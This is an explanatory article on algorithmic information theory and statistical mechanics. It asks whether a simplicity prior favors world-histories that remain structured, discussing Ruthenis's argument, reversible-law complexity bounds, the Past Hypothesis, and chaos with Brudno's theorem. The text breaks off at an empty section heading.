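# Does algorithmic simplicity favor histories that stay structured over time?

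## What does it mean for a simplicity prior to favor a structured history?

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, giving higher probabilities to those with shorter descriptions. It is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. People usually apply it to theories or sequences of data, but it also applies to whole worlds. A world's probability then depends on the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the full record of what happens in it over some stretch of time, with shorter programs giving higher probabilities.

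Our world has order at many levels. Atoms make up cells and cells make up organisms, and a person can learn how organisms behave while knowing almost nothing about atoms. This order has also lasted a long time. Lasting order may be typical of simple worlds, in which case a simplicity prior would lead us to expect it. Alternatively, a simple world may need only one orderly moment, perhaps its first, and could fall into disorder right afterwards. Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of reasoning agents), argued for the first possibility in September 2025 and soon encountered the second. Deciding between them requires some algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of descriptions, and some statistical mechanics, which relates the visible behavior of matter to the motion of its parts.

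### Kolmogorov complexity and the prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer and then halts. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s.

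A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a program that prints it needs only a loop, the symbol 0 and the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits to write. A record of a thousand fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain why in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by counting programs. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so the fraction of strings of a given length that a program can shorten by more than k bits is less than 2^−k. Fewer than one in a million of the possible thousand-flip records can be shortened by more than twenty bits.

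A string can look random and still be simple. The digits of π have no visible pattern, yet a short program can generate any number of them. How disordered a world looks at a given moment is therefore a poor guide to how many bits it takes to describe that moment.

K(x) depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. If one computer can run a compiler for another's language, then any program for the second can run on the first with the compiler added, and the compiler's length is the same for every x. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) give a deliberately pessimistic estimate of this constant by imagining two computers so different that a translator between them takes 12 gibibytes, or about 10^11 bits. That is very small compared with the complexity of a visible quantity of matter, but if two histories differ in complexity by only a few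 thousand bits, changing the computer could reverse which one is simpler.

A more awkward property of K is that no program can compute it for every string. One can run all short programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has printed x so far, which gives better and better upper bounds, but a shorter program that would print x may always still be running. Claims that something is complex therefore rest on counting and hold for most members of a set, but nobody can rule out a shorter description of one particular world.

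A description-length prior gives each string, or each history, a weight of 2^−K(x), so every extra bit halves the weight. If the program for the thousand zeros takes 50 bits and the program for a given record of flips takes a little over 1,000, the zeros get more than 2^950 times the weight. One justification for this formula comes from imagining a program written by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of length L then has probability 2^−L, and the shortest programs for a string account for most of its chance of appearing. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives a preference for simple worlds from the same assumption, that the world is the output of a randomly chosen program.

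A simplicity prior can favor one history over another without favoring one kind of history over another. A typical record of a thousand coin flips has no pattern, so it takes about 1,000 bits to describe, plus the bits needed to state its length. Its weight is therefore only about 2^-1000 times that of a string of a thousand zeros. But there are about 2^1000 such patternless records, so together they have about the same weight as the string of zeros alone, to within a constant factor. Showing that a structured history is simpler than an unstructured one therefore doesn't show that structured histories have most of the weight.

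Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applied these ideas to universes. He treated each program's output as the record of a universe, written as a list of states separated by commas. By the same counting as before, almost all such records are incompressible, while a few come from very short programs. Schmidhuber argued that because our own universe's record has been regular so far, the prior suggests that a short program is producing it. He therefore hoped that it would stay regular instead of "drifting off into irregularity". His later *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derived the general result that any universe without a short description has low probability. That result does not by itself justify his hope, because a short program guarantees a short description of the whole record, but does not obviously guarantee that each state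 in it will look orderly to anyone living there.

### States, histories and entropy

A system's microstate is its state in full detail. For a gas of n molecules, classical mechanics specifies it with 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look the same at a chosen coarser level, such as all the arrangements of molecules that give a gas a certain volume, temperature and pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) stresses that each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, but many microstates can share the same macrostate. For example, swapping two molecules of a gas changes its microstate but not its temperature.

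A coarse-graining is a division of all microstates into macrostates or small cells. The cells matter because an exact position may have infinitely many digits, and no finite program can print them if they follow no pattern. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore round every position and momentum to a high but finite precision, and they take the complexity of a state to be that of the cell it falls in. The length of the description then depends partly on how fine the cells are.

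A history is the full sequence of a world's states over a stretch of time. A law connects one state to the next, and it is reversible if each state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor. For example, moving the top card of a deck to the bottom is reversible, because the earlier order can be worked out from the result. Sorting the deck by suit and number is irreversible, because every order leads to the same sorted deck. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible. They also conserve volume in the space of possible states, so a set of states can change shape over time but not size.

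Laws make the description of a history much shorter than a list of its states. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) gives the example of celestial mechanics, which lets us calculate centuries of planetary observations from the planets' masses, positions and velocities at one moment. Similarly, a program for one of Schmidhuber's universes needs only the first state and the rule that computes each state from the one before.

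Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of the number of microstates in a macrostate. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and physicists multiply by a constant to get joules per kelvin. When a wall holding a thousand gas molecules in the left half of a box is removed, the gas spreads until it fills the box evenly. It is then at equilibrium, the condition in which an isolated gas settles. Each molecule has twice as much room as before, so the number of possible arrangements has doubled a thousand times and the entropy has risen by 1,000 bits. A liter of air has an entropy of roughly 8 joules per kelvin, which is close to 10^24 bits.

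### Describing a state in two parts

The two-part description connects entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. It describes an object x by naming a set A that contains x, then specifying which member of A is x. Naming the set takes K(A) bits. Specifying the member takes log|A| bits, where |A| is the number of members, because x's position in an ordered list of them identifies it. The total, K(A) + log|A|, cannot be less than K(x) by more than a constant, because the two parts together describe x.

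Semenov and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0. Suppose a thousand tosses yield 333 zeros and 667 ones, and let A be the set of all sequences with those counts. Specifying A requires two numbers, which take about 20 bits plus a little overhead. Identifying the sequence within A takes about 913 more bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences in A. The total is about 933 bits, compared with 1,000 for writing out the sequence directly, and most sequences in A have no description much shorter than 933 bits.

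Other choices of A are less useful. If A contains every sequence of a thousand bits, naming it takes almost no bits, but the second part takes the full 1,000 because A leaves out the one regularity the sequence has. If A contains only x, the second part takes zero bits, but the first takes all K(x) bits and mixes the accidents of the tosses with the regularities. The two-part total is also only an upper limit on K(x), which can be far lower when x has a pattern that A leaves out. For example, the sequence of 333 zeros followed by 667 ones belongs to the original set but has a description far shorter than 933 bits.

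For a physical system, A can be a macrostate. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that a hundred macroscopic quantities, each to a dozen significant figures, take only a few thousand bits to write down. The second part is the entropy. Describing a microstate of a liter of air therefore takes a few thousand bits for the macroscopic quantities and about 10^24 bits for which molecule is where. Any set with a short description can serve as the macrostate. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a bookshelf, where A is the set of configurations that fit the way the books are sorted.

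### Three meanings of "structured"

People who call a world structured may mean any of three properties. The first is an orderly snapshot, where the macrostate at a given moment has a short description. The second is orderly succession, where macrostates follow one another by a simple rule, so someone who knows the present macrostate can predict much about the next without looking at the molecules. The third is layering, where patterns exist at several levels at once, such as atoms, cells, organisms and populations, and each level has its own regularities.

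A gas at equilibrium has the first two in full. Its volume, temperature and pressure completely describe its macrostate, and its rule of succession is very simple because the gas stays as it is for any practical length of time. But it has almost no layering, since there is no interesting level of structure between the molecules and the gas as a whole.

A living planet is nearly the opposite. It has a great deal of layering. At any resolution fine enough to show the organisms, its macrostate takes a very long description, which includes the coastlines, the forests and the genomes. Succession is only partly orderly. The seasons return on schedule and offspring resemble their parents, but a storm or a mutation can depend on details too small to appear in the macrostate.

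A history can also have orderly succession without orderly snapshots, or the reverse. Describing the order of a thousand randomly shelved books takes about 8,500 bits, but if nobody touches them, the rule of succession is just that the order stays the same. A gas could instead sit entirely in the left or right half of its box at each step, as if by a coin flip. Each macrostate then takes one bit to describe, but no rule predicts the next, so a million steps take a million bits for the macrostates alone.

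The number of bits needed to describe something does not show whether it is layered. In a passage that Semenov and colleagues quote, the physicist Charles Bennett called a perfect crystal, a gas, a string of zeros and a random sequence intuitively trivial, and contrasted them with the human body and the digits of π, which carry signs of a long causal history. Yet at the level of microstates, a perfect crystal has about the shortest description matter can have, and a gas at equilibrium has about the longest. A body falls somewhere between the two. A living planet takes fewer bits to describe than the same atoms at equilibrium with the same energy, but this is because its entropy is lower, and a trivial arrangement with equally low entropy would need as few.

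The answer to the main question may therefore differ from one meaning to another. A prior might favor worlds that are orderly at some moment, whether or not the order persists. It might favor orderly succession, which even a gas that never changes would satisfy. Layering is the hardest to argue for, because the simplest worlds have none. Schmidhuber mentions a universe whose record is only commas, one empty state after another, which is perfectly regular and far too simple for anything to live or learn in it. No argument from simplicity can favor layered worlds over that one. The claim worth testing is that, among worlds with laws and contents something like ours, a history that keeps its structure has a shorter description than one that loses it.

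### The dispute

Ruthenis made the claim in the last part of a series on world-models, the internal representations a learner uses to predict its environment. Ruthenis argued that histories that "abstract well", meaning they have robust layers with simple laws of their own, are simpler because a high-level description states once what many low-level details would otherwise repeat. A commenter objected that if the lowest-level laws are very simple, those laws and the initial conditions generate the entire history, so describing the higher levels saves nothing further. Ruthenis first replied that structure might shorten the initial conditions themselves, but then conceded the main point, that only one state needs a short description and all the others can be arbitrarily unstructured. Simulating a world for longer within a given error requires more digits of its initial state, so Ruthenis tried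 to rescue the claim by suggesting that describing the structures that arise later may be a shorter way to specify those digits than writing them out. Ruthenis called this reasoning "pretty raw" and asked readers to look for errors.

Ruthenis put all of this in anthropic terms, reasoning about which world an observer should expect to be in. He took as a premise the cosmologist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists, and supposed that some process gives simpler histories a larger share of reality, so that more observers find themselves in them. But Ruthenis regarded the premise mainly as an aid to thinking, and expected the argument to hold when restated in terms of Occam's razor. In that version there is one world, and a person who has not yet examined it must decide how much credence to give each theory of it. The question is then whether theories on which order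 lasts deserve more credence in advance than theories with equally simple laws on which order soon breaks down.

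## Why might one simple moment be enough under reversible laws?

The saving that Ruthenis expected from high-level descriptions is easiest to see when many small parts move together. Suppose a crystal fragment of a thousand atoms drifts across a room. If locating each atom separately takes 60 bits, locating them all takes 60,000 bits. Locating the whole fragment also takes 60 bits, but the description then needs only each atom's small offset from its expected place in the crystal. If each offset takes 20 bits, the total falls to 20,060 bits.

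Ruthenis expressed the saving in terms of Shannon entropy, H, the average number of bits needed to describe a random quantity. For two quantities X and Y, H(XY) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y), where the mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits they share. At the end of the formula in the post, Ruthenis mistakenly makes this total greater than H(X) + H(Y). It is smaller whenever X and Y share any information. If each takes 100 bits and they share 60, describing them together takes 140 bits instead of 200. The error doesn't affect Ruthenis's explanation that separate descriptions count the shared information twice, which fits the corrected formula.

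The saving grows over time if the high level has simple laws of its own. The fragment's path follows from its position and velocity, so the description doesn't have to specify its position at every step. Ruthenis had in mind laws like those of chemistry, evolution and microeconomics, with each level shortening the description of the one below. The levels can be imperfect, because the description can include some extra bits for an exception, such as the fall of a government, and then continue as before.

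Ruthenis also argued that without robust levels, the high-level history amounts to a random walk, which takes a great many bits to describe. A complete low-level description must then be long too, because it also fixes the high-level history and so can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that history.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the alternative to a layered description is a long list of states. The commenter objected that the lowest-level law and the initial conditions can replace the list, since running the law produces the atoms, the crystal and every correlation between them. The random-walk argument fails for the same reason. If a short program generates the low-level history, adding a rule for coarse-graining gives a short program for the high-level history, even if that history looks random, as the digits of π do.

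### A bound on the length of a history

The objection becomes precise as a bound on K. Let U be a reversible law, s₀ the first state, s_t the state after t steps, and T the number of steps in the whole history. Assume that the states form a discrete set, such as the arrangements of full and empty cells on a grid, so that a program can print any of them exactly. Then for every t from 0 to T,

K(history) ≤ K(U) + K(s_t) + K(t) + K(T) + c,

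where c is a constant that depends only on the computer.

We can prove this by writing a program of that length. The program contains the shortest programs for U, s_t, t and T, one after another. Each marks its own end, so the computer can tell them apart. The program first has to work backward from s_t, although it contains only the forward law. It tries possible states one by one, applying U to each, until it finds the state whose successor is s_t. Because U is reversible, exactly one state passes this test. After t such searches the program has s₀, and it then applies U forward T times and prints every state on the way. The searches could take longer than the age of the universe, but K measures only a program's length, not its running time.

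Reversibility matters when working backward from a later state. A sorted deck of cards could have come from any of about 2^226 orders, so specifying the order before sorting would take up to 226 extra bits. Under an irreversible law, a simple first state still gives the history a short description, but a simple later state may not.

Nearly the same program bounds the complexity of single states. It starts from s₀ and stops after t steps, so K(s_t) is at most K(s₀) + K(U) + K(t) + c. Reversible laws can also be run backward from s_t, so K(s₀) is at most K(s_t) + K(U) + K(t) + c. The two complexities therefore differ by at most about K(U) + K(t).

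Consider a grid of a million cells, where a typical arrangement takes about a million bits to describe. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can print the first arrangement, and the law takes 500 bits. A typical number of steps around 10^20 takes about 66 bits to write, since 2^66 is close to 10^20, and perhaps ten more to mark where the number ends. (A round number like 10^20 takes fewer, because a program can compute it from 10 and 20.) After that many steps the arrangement may look patternless, yet describing it takes at most about 1,576 bits plus the constant. The same limit applies to the entire history up to that step, although a list of its states would fill 10^26 bits. If the 1,000-bit arrangement came in the middle of the history, the program would also have to specify when, which would add at most about 76 bits.

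The limit is the same whether the grid fills with lasting structures or dissolves into apparent noise after ten steps. The history also can't be simpler than its first state by more than a constant, because a short program can extract that state from the history. The law and one state therefore account for nearly all the bits needed to describe the history. Lasting structure doesn't shorten the description any further, which is why Ruthenis conceded that one simple moment would be enough.

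### How much complexity can later states gain?

Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, showed that a simple state can lead to complex ones if the history is long enough, because the time t in the bound can itself be a very complex number. In his model, each state is a whole number from 0 to P − 1. The law multiplies the number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after division by P. With P = 16, a multiplier of 5 and an added constant of 3, a history that starts at 0 runs 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and then returns to 0. It visits each of the sixteen states once, in an order that looks haphazard.

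The same multiplier and constant also work when P is 2^1000. The history then passes through every number of up to 1,000 bits before it repeats. A very short program prints the whole cycle, but almost every number in it takes about 1,000 bits to print alone, so a history can be far simpler than nearly all of its states. A program that prints one state is longer because it must specify when to stop, and a typical stopping time is itself a 1,000-bit number.

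For a simple starting state and a short law, Zurek found that the complexity of the state grows roughly as log₂ t until it levels off at log₂ P, the value Boltzmann's formula gives for P equally likely states. This growth is so slow that with P = 2^1000, the state needs about 2^500 steps, or 3 × 10^150, to get halfway to that limit. Zurek noted that real gases relax much faster. When the gas of a thousand molecules expands into the whole box, it gains 1,000 bits of Boltzmann entropy almost at once. If an exact discrete law governed the gas, the complexity of its microstate could grow in 10^20 steps by at most the bits of the law plus about 76 more. Its Boltzmann entropy rises much further because the macrostate leaves out the details that would reveal where the molecules came from. Even if the universe took one step every Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, its present age in steps could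 be written in about 200 bits.

Zurek's result needs a simple starting state. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) replaced that condition with a more general one in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*. They postulated that a system's initial state and the map that takes it to its final state are algorithmically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. Under this postulate, a one-to-one map never makes the state simpler by more than a constant.

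Their proof that K(D(s)) is at least K(s), up to a constant, has three steps. First, because s and D are independent, knowing the shortest program for D doesn't make s easier to describe. Second, given that program, s and D(s) are equally hard to describe, because each can be computed from the other. Third, D(s) is at least as hard to describe without the program as with it.

When D is a short law repeated t times, the condition amounts to s being independent of t. In Zurek's cycle, a typical 1,000-bit number eventually turns into 0, losing about 1,000 bits of complexity, but each starting number takes a different number of steps. The starting number can therefore be computed from the right t, so s and t are not independent.

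Baumeler and Wolf (2016), in *Causality*, argued for a similar law, that the complexity of the contents of a reversible computer's memory tape cannot decrease. They work in the limit of ever-longer strings, where a difference of a few hundred bits becomes negligible.

The theorem of Janzing and colleagues rules out a fall in complexity but doesn't guarantee a rise, and any rise can't exceed K(D). They call Zurek's logarithmic growth "rather weak", but their own example shows how little more growth is possible. The particles on a grid all start in a rectangular block in one corner, which takes only a few bits to describe. The law then scatters them into an arrangement that looks generic. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pattern might keep the new arrangement simple, but dismiss this as unlikely. However, if the law is short and has run for any ordinary length of time, their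 upper bound guarantees such a pattern, because the arrangement can be described as the corner block after t steps of the law.

### Where can the simple moment lie?

The bound doesn't require the simple state to come first. If it comes at the start, t is 0 and takes almost no bits to specify. If it comes at the end, t equals T, which the program contains anyway. Specifying a particular moment in the middle of a history of 10^20 steps typically takes about 66 bits, so a history with its simple state there gets about 10^-20 times the weight of one with its simple state at the start or the end. But there are about 10^20 such moments, so a description-length prior gives them together roughly the same weight as the start or the end.

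A chance dip in complexity can't replace a simple state. Epstein (2023), in *Uniform Tests and Algorithmic Thermodynamic Entropy*, proved that under reversible dynamics a state's algorithmic entropy, a version of K for continuous states, must fluctuate, and that dips of n bits occur at most about 2^−n of the time. At that rate, the deepest dip in 10^20 steps would be around 66 bits. A program that started from the dip would save those bits on the state but need about as many to specify the time.

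But the history depends heavily on when the simple state occurs. If it comes in the middle, disorder typically grows in both directions away from it. If it comes at the end, the history looks like a film of an ordinary world played backward, with scattered molecules gathering in a corner. In our world, disorder has grown in one direction for as far back as anyone can tell.

Physicists face a related problem when they explain why gases spread out. Wallace (2021), in *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, discusses the assumption that the correlations between molecules in the initial state have a reasonably simple mathematical form. He regards the grounds for thinking that such states behave normally from then on as heuristic but extremely strong. However, he has to explicitly exclude descriptions that take a simple state, run it forward and then reverse it in time,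 because the resulting gas would un-mix. Kolmogorov complexity allows such descriptions. The reversed state takes only about K(U) + K(t) more bits to describe than the simple one, so the prior still gives weight to worlds that begin in apparent disorder and become orderly later.

A simple state in Wallace's sense also behaves normally when a physicist calculates backward from it, which would give a past more disordered than the present. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) explains that Wallace avoids this by making the simple state the first one, so that there is no past to calculate. This restricts where the simple moment lies, which the bit count alone does not do.

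### The Past Hypothesis

The standard assumption about the beginning is that the universe started in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this postulate the Past Hypothesis in 2000, and he leaves the details to cosmology. In his wording, which Wallace (2023) discusses in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, the world began in whatever "low-entropy highly-condensed big-bang sort of macrocondition" cosmologists eventually settle on.

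Without the postulate, counting microstates gives absurd answers about the past. Most microstates that match the present macrostate lead to higher entropy in the future, as expected. But because the laws are reversible, most of them also came from higher entropy. If all of them were equally likely, fossils would probably have formed by chance from a more disordered world, without any dinosaurs having lived. Postulating low entropy at some earlier moment, such as the start of an experiment, leaves the same problem for the time before it, since most histories through that moment came from higher entropy. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) follows this regress to the beginning of the universe, where it stops.

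Philosophers usually pair the Past Hypothesis with a Statistical Postulate, which makes every microstate in the initial macrostate equally likely. In *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, Dorst (2023) reports that many who think of laws as the best summary of what happens would count both as fundamental laws. But Dorst argues that the Past Hypothesis is unnecessary.

Wallace (2011), in *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis*, accepts that physics needs some hypothesis about the early universe but denies that it should be about entropy. He explains why in his talk *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis* (Wallace, 2014). If the motion of every molecule were reversed in a gas that had just reached equilibrium, the gas would leave equilibrium and retrace its earlier states, even though its entropy started at the maximum. The usual equations for gases fail here because the molecules' motions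 are delicately correlated. According to Wallace, those equations work only if the initial microstate lacks such correlations, whatever its entropy. Albert, who was in the audience, largely agreed, but replied that defenders of the Past Hypothesis want something more ambitious, a single account of how people can reason about both the past and the future.

### Does simplicity favor a low-entropy beginning?

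Some people have proposed that a simplicity prior would make the Past Hypothesis unsurprising. With the laws held fixed, a program that specifies a smooth, hot early universe is much shorter than one that specifies an arbitrary arrangement of the same particles. The two-part description length, K(A) + log|A|, gives the size of the difference. If K(A) is the same for two macrostates, a typical state in the lower-entropy one is simpler by the full difference in entropy.

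In a 2014 online discussion, a participant objected that this only moves bits from one part of the description to another. A low-entropy microstate takes fewer bits to specify once its macrostate is known, but specifying the macrostate also takes bits, and the total should be the same for every microstate.

The objection is right about most sets of microstates. Number the thousand molecules in the box and assign each to the left or right half by flipping a coin. The set of microstates matching this list has 1,000 bits less entropy than the gas has when it can fill the whole box. But the list takes 1,000 bits to write down, so the total description is no shorter. The assignment "all on the left" gives the same entropy but takes only a few bits to write down, which saves almost all of the 1,000 bits. Low entropy makes a state simple only when the low-entropy set has a short description. Such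 sets are rare, by the counting argument, but a simplicity prior gives them extra weight.

A typical low-entropy state gets more weight than a typical high-entropy state, but there are far more high-entropy states. For a fixed coarse-graining with a short description, these two effects cancel. A typical microstate in macrostate A has a weight of about 2^−K(A) divided by |A|, so the |A| microstates together get about 2^−K(A), whatever the entropy of A. "All on the left" and "spread evenly through the box" both have short descriptions, so their total weights are similar, to within a modest factor. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't make a low-entropy beginning much more likely than a beginning at equilibrium. But it removes the enormous penalty from a prior that treats all microstates as equally likely, which gives "all on the left" a probability of only 2^-1000.

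Once the prior gives the two beginnings similar weight, evidence can decide between them. Suppose someone looks into the box early on and finds all the molecules on the left. This is expected if the world began that way, but if it began at equilibrium, it would require a fluctuation with a probability of about 2^-1000. The low-entropy beginning is therefore far more probable. The same reasoning works for a universe with visible order, although it becomes harder if a much smaller fluctuation could produce a lone observer with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past* (2024) also warns that explanations based on what observers could see depend on the assumed prior over possible worlds. It proposes instead that any meaningful measure of entropy already requires an initial state with little information in it.

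Gravity somewhat strengthens the case for a low-entropy beginning. In a box of ordinary gas, an even spread of matter is easy to describe and has the highest entropy. On the scale of the universe, an even spread is still easy to describe, but it has low entropy because matter can gain entropy by collapsing into stars and black holes. In the discussion after his 2014 talk, Wallace suggested that there may be good general reasons to expect the initial macrostate to be simple, and that in gravitating systems simple states tend to have low entropy.

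Cosmology may make the second part of the description unnecessary. Wallace (2023) concludes that current theory points to one particular quantum state for the early universe, the local quantum vacuum. A set with one member has log|A| = 0, so naming the set would give the state completely, and any further bits would specify an observer's quantum branch. In classical mechanics, by contrast, the starting macrostate leaves the exact positions and momenta open, so a program has to supply them to as many digits as the history requires.

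## How much of the initial state does a chaotic history use up?

A program that simulates a world described by real numbers can contain only finitely many digits of the initial state, so the simulation starts with a small error. The number of digits a history requires depends on how fast that error grows. For a planet orbiting a single star, an error in the starting speed causes an error in the predicted position that grows in proportion to the time elapsed. In a chaotic system, such as a gas of colliding molecules, a small error grows exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor over equal intervals of time. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

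The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast a small error grows. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, they are about δ₀e^(λt) apart after time t. An exponent of ln 2, or about 0.693 per step, means the error doubles at each step. The exponent is an average, and the error may shrink for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of an error that changes by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The error ends up 32 times as large, which is an average factor of 2 per step. Exponential growth has to stop once the error is about as large as the space in which the system moves, so the exponent describes only small errors.

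### How many digits does a prediction need?

Suppose the error at time t must stay below ε. Then δ₀e^(λt) can be at most ε, so δ₀ can be at most εe^(−λt). Locating a number between 0 and 1 to within δ₀ takes about log₂(1/δ₀) bits. The initial state therefore needs about

log₂(1/ε) + λt/ln 2 bits.

The first term is the precision required at the end, and the second is the precision lost over the steps. If the error doubles at each step and has to stay below 2^-10 for 1,000 steps, the initial state needs 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 bits. If the error grew only in proportion to the number of steps, 20 bits would be enough.

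Even in the chaotic case, the law makes the description much shorter than the 10,000 bits needed to list all 1,000 states to ten bits each. According to *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022), this advantage disappears if each recorded state has k bits and the system loses k bits of precision between one record and the next, because listing the states then takes no more bits than computing them. But recording the states more often restores the advantage, because the system loses less precision between records.

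The program can supply some of the digits later, as corrections. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues imagine sending a chaotic history to a friend on Mars, who knows the law and runs it on a computer. Whenever the friend's error reaches the tolerance, the sender transmits a correction. In the example above, the sender could first send the state to 20 bits, enough for ten steps, and then 10 more bits every ten steps. Reaching step 1,000 takes 99 corrections, so the total is 20 + 990 = 1,010 bits, the same as before.

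The bound on a history's complexity under reversible laws assumed that a program could print each state exactly. No program can do this for typical real numbers, so the bound is then infinite and uninformative, as Bédard and Bergeron point out. We can instead give the initial state to as many digits as we need to compute the history, but then the length of its description depends on how long the history lasts.

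### The baker's map

The baker's map is a simple chaotic law in which these digits are easy to see. Its states are the points (x, y) of a square with sides of length 1. Each step stretches the square to twice its width, flattens it to half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right half on top of the left. In symbols, (x, y) becomes (2x − d, (y + d)/2), where d is 0 if the point is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half.

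In binary, the coordinates are x = 0.a₁a₂a₃… and y = 0.b₁b₂b₃…. Doubling x moves its digits one place to the left. The digit a₁ drops off the front of x and becomes the first digit of y, so the new coordinates are x = 0.a₂a₃a₄… and y = 0.a₁b₁b₂…. For example, the point with x = 0.1011 and y = 0.01 moves to x = 0.011 and y = 0.101. If we write both coordinates as a single row of digits, …b₃b₂b₁.a₁a₂a₃…, each step moves the dot one place to the right.

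The map loses no digits, so it is reversible. Moving the first digit of y back to the front of x undoes a step. The map also preserves area, because it doubles widths and halves heights. It shares both properties with the laws of classical mechanics. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, notes that swapping x and y, applying the map and swapping them again takes the point one step backward. Because of this symmetry, the map has no preferred direction of time.

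Suppose an observer can see only whether the point is in the left or right half of the square. The first digit of x determines this, and each step moves the next digit into first place. A record of 1,000 observations therefore gives the first 1,000 digits of x. The thousandth digit initially changes the point's position by only 2^-1000, but it determines the thousandth observation. If the digits are typical, the record takes about 1,000 bits to describe, even though the law is very short and deterministic.

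### Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy and Brudno's theorem

Each step of the baker's map reveals one new bit of its initial state. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy extends this count to other systems. Suppose we divide the space of states into finitely many cells and record which cell the system is in at each step. Each possible record of n steps has a probability equal to the share of starting points that produce it, and H_n is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities. As n grows, H_n/n approaches a limit, which is the entropy rate for that choice of cells. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the highest rate that any choice of cells can give or approach.

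For the baker's map with left and right halves, there are 2^n equally likely records, so H_n is n bits and the rate is one bit per step. With four vertical strips, the first observation reveals two digits of x, but each later one still reveals only one new digit, so H_n becomes n + 1 bits and the rate stays the same.

Boffetta and colleagues explain that the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy typically equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, divided by ln 2 to give bits. The baker's map has an exponent of ln 2 in the horizontal direction and −ln 2 in the vertical. Only the horizontal exponent counts, because shrinking errors require no extra digits. In a gas, errors grow in an enormous number of directions at once, so the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy replaces λ/ln 2 in the precision formula.

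A theorem that A. A. Brudno proved in the early 1980s connects this entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. Let ω₁, ω₂, … be the cells that the system visits. The theorem applies to ergodic laws, meaning those under which the space can't be divided into two regions of positive volume that never exchange points. In the general form given by Zimmermann (2021), in *Fiber entropy and algorithmic complexity of random orbits*, it states that for almost every starting point,

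K(ω₁ω₂…ω_n)/n → h as n grows,

where h is the entropy rate for the chosen cells. If the cells are fine enough, h is the full Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have a total volume of zero.

The theorem makes sense if we count records. When n is large, about 2^(hn) records account for nearly all the volume, and each has a probability of about 2^(−hn). Giving a record's position in a list of 2^(hn) takes hn bits, and there are too few short programs for most of these records to have a much shorter description. This is also true of reversible systems, for which Benatti, Khabbazi Oskouei and Shafiei Deh Abad (2017) state the theorem in *Quantum entropy and complexity*. They also prove a quantum counterpart for chains of spins.

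Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2008) showed in *Effective Symbolic Dynamics, Random Points, Statistical Behavior, Complexity and Entropy* that Brudno's theorem holds for every Martin-Löf random starting point, provided a program can compute the law and the volumes. A Martin-Löf random point passes every statistical test a program could carry out. But a random starting point guarantees only the long-run rate. *Algorithmic Chaos* notes that an infinite random sequence can begin with a regular stretch of any length. Under the baker's map, a point whose x begins with a million zeros stays in the left half for a million steps, whatever its later digits are.

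### Weak chaos

When the entropy is zero, Brudno's theorem shows only that the length of a typical history's shortest description grows more slowly than the number of steps. Galatolo (2018), in *Information, initial condition sensitivity and dimension in weakly chaotic dynamical systems*, compares several ways this can happen. One example is the Manneville map, a simplified model of turbulence that comes in bursts. It replaces x with x + x^z and keeps only the fractional part. When x is close to 0, x^z is tiny, so the point moves slowly for many steps before it starts to jump around. A description can record each slow stretch by giving little more than the number of steps it lasts.

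For a version of this map made of straight segments, the number of bits needed to describe almost every history grows roughly as n^(1/(z−1)) when z is greater than 2. With z = 3, this is the square root of n, so a million steps take on the order of a thousand bits instead of a million. *Information, complexity and entropy* predicts even slower growth for the logistic map, which replaces x with rx(1 − x), at the threshold of chaos, where r is about 3.57. The number of bits there should grow only about as fast as log n, which is around 20 bits for a million steps. At a fixed resolution in a bounded space, the number of bits can't grow faster than in proportion to n, because a program can always list the cells one by one.

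A typical history therefore has a shorter description if the system reveals its initial state slowly. But this doesn't give quiet laws an advantage that grows with time, because a chaotic law has about 2^(hn) typical histories. As with the records of coin flips, their number makes up for their small individual weights.

### Starting points with short descriptions

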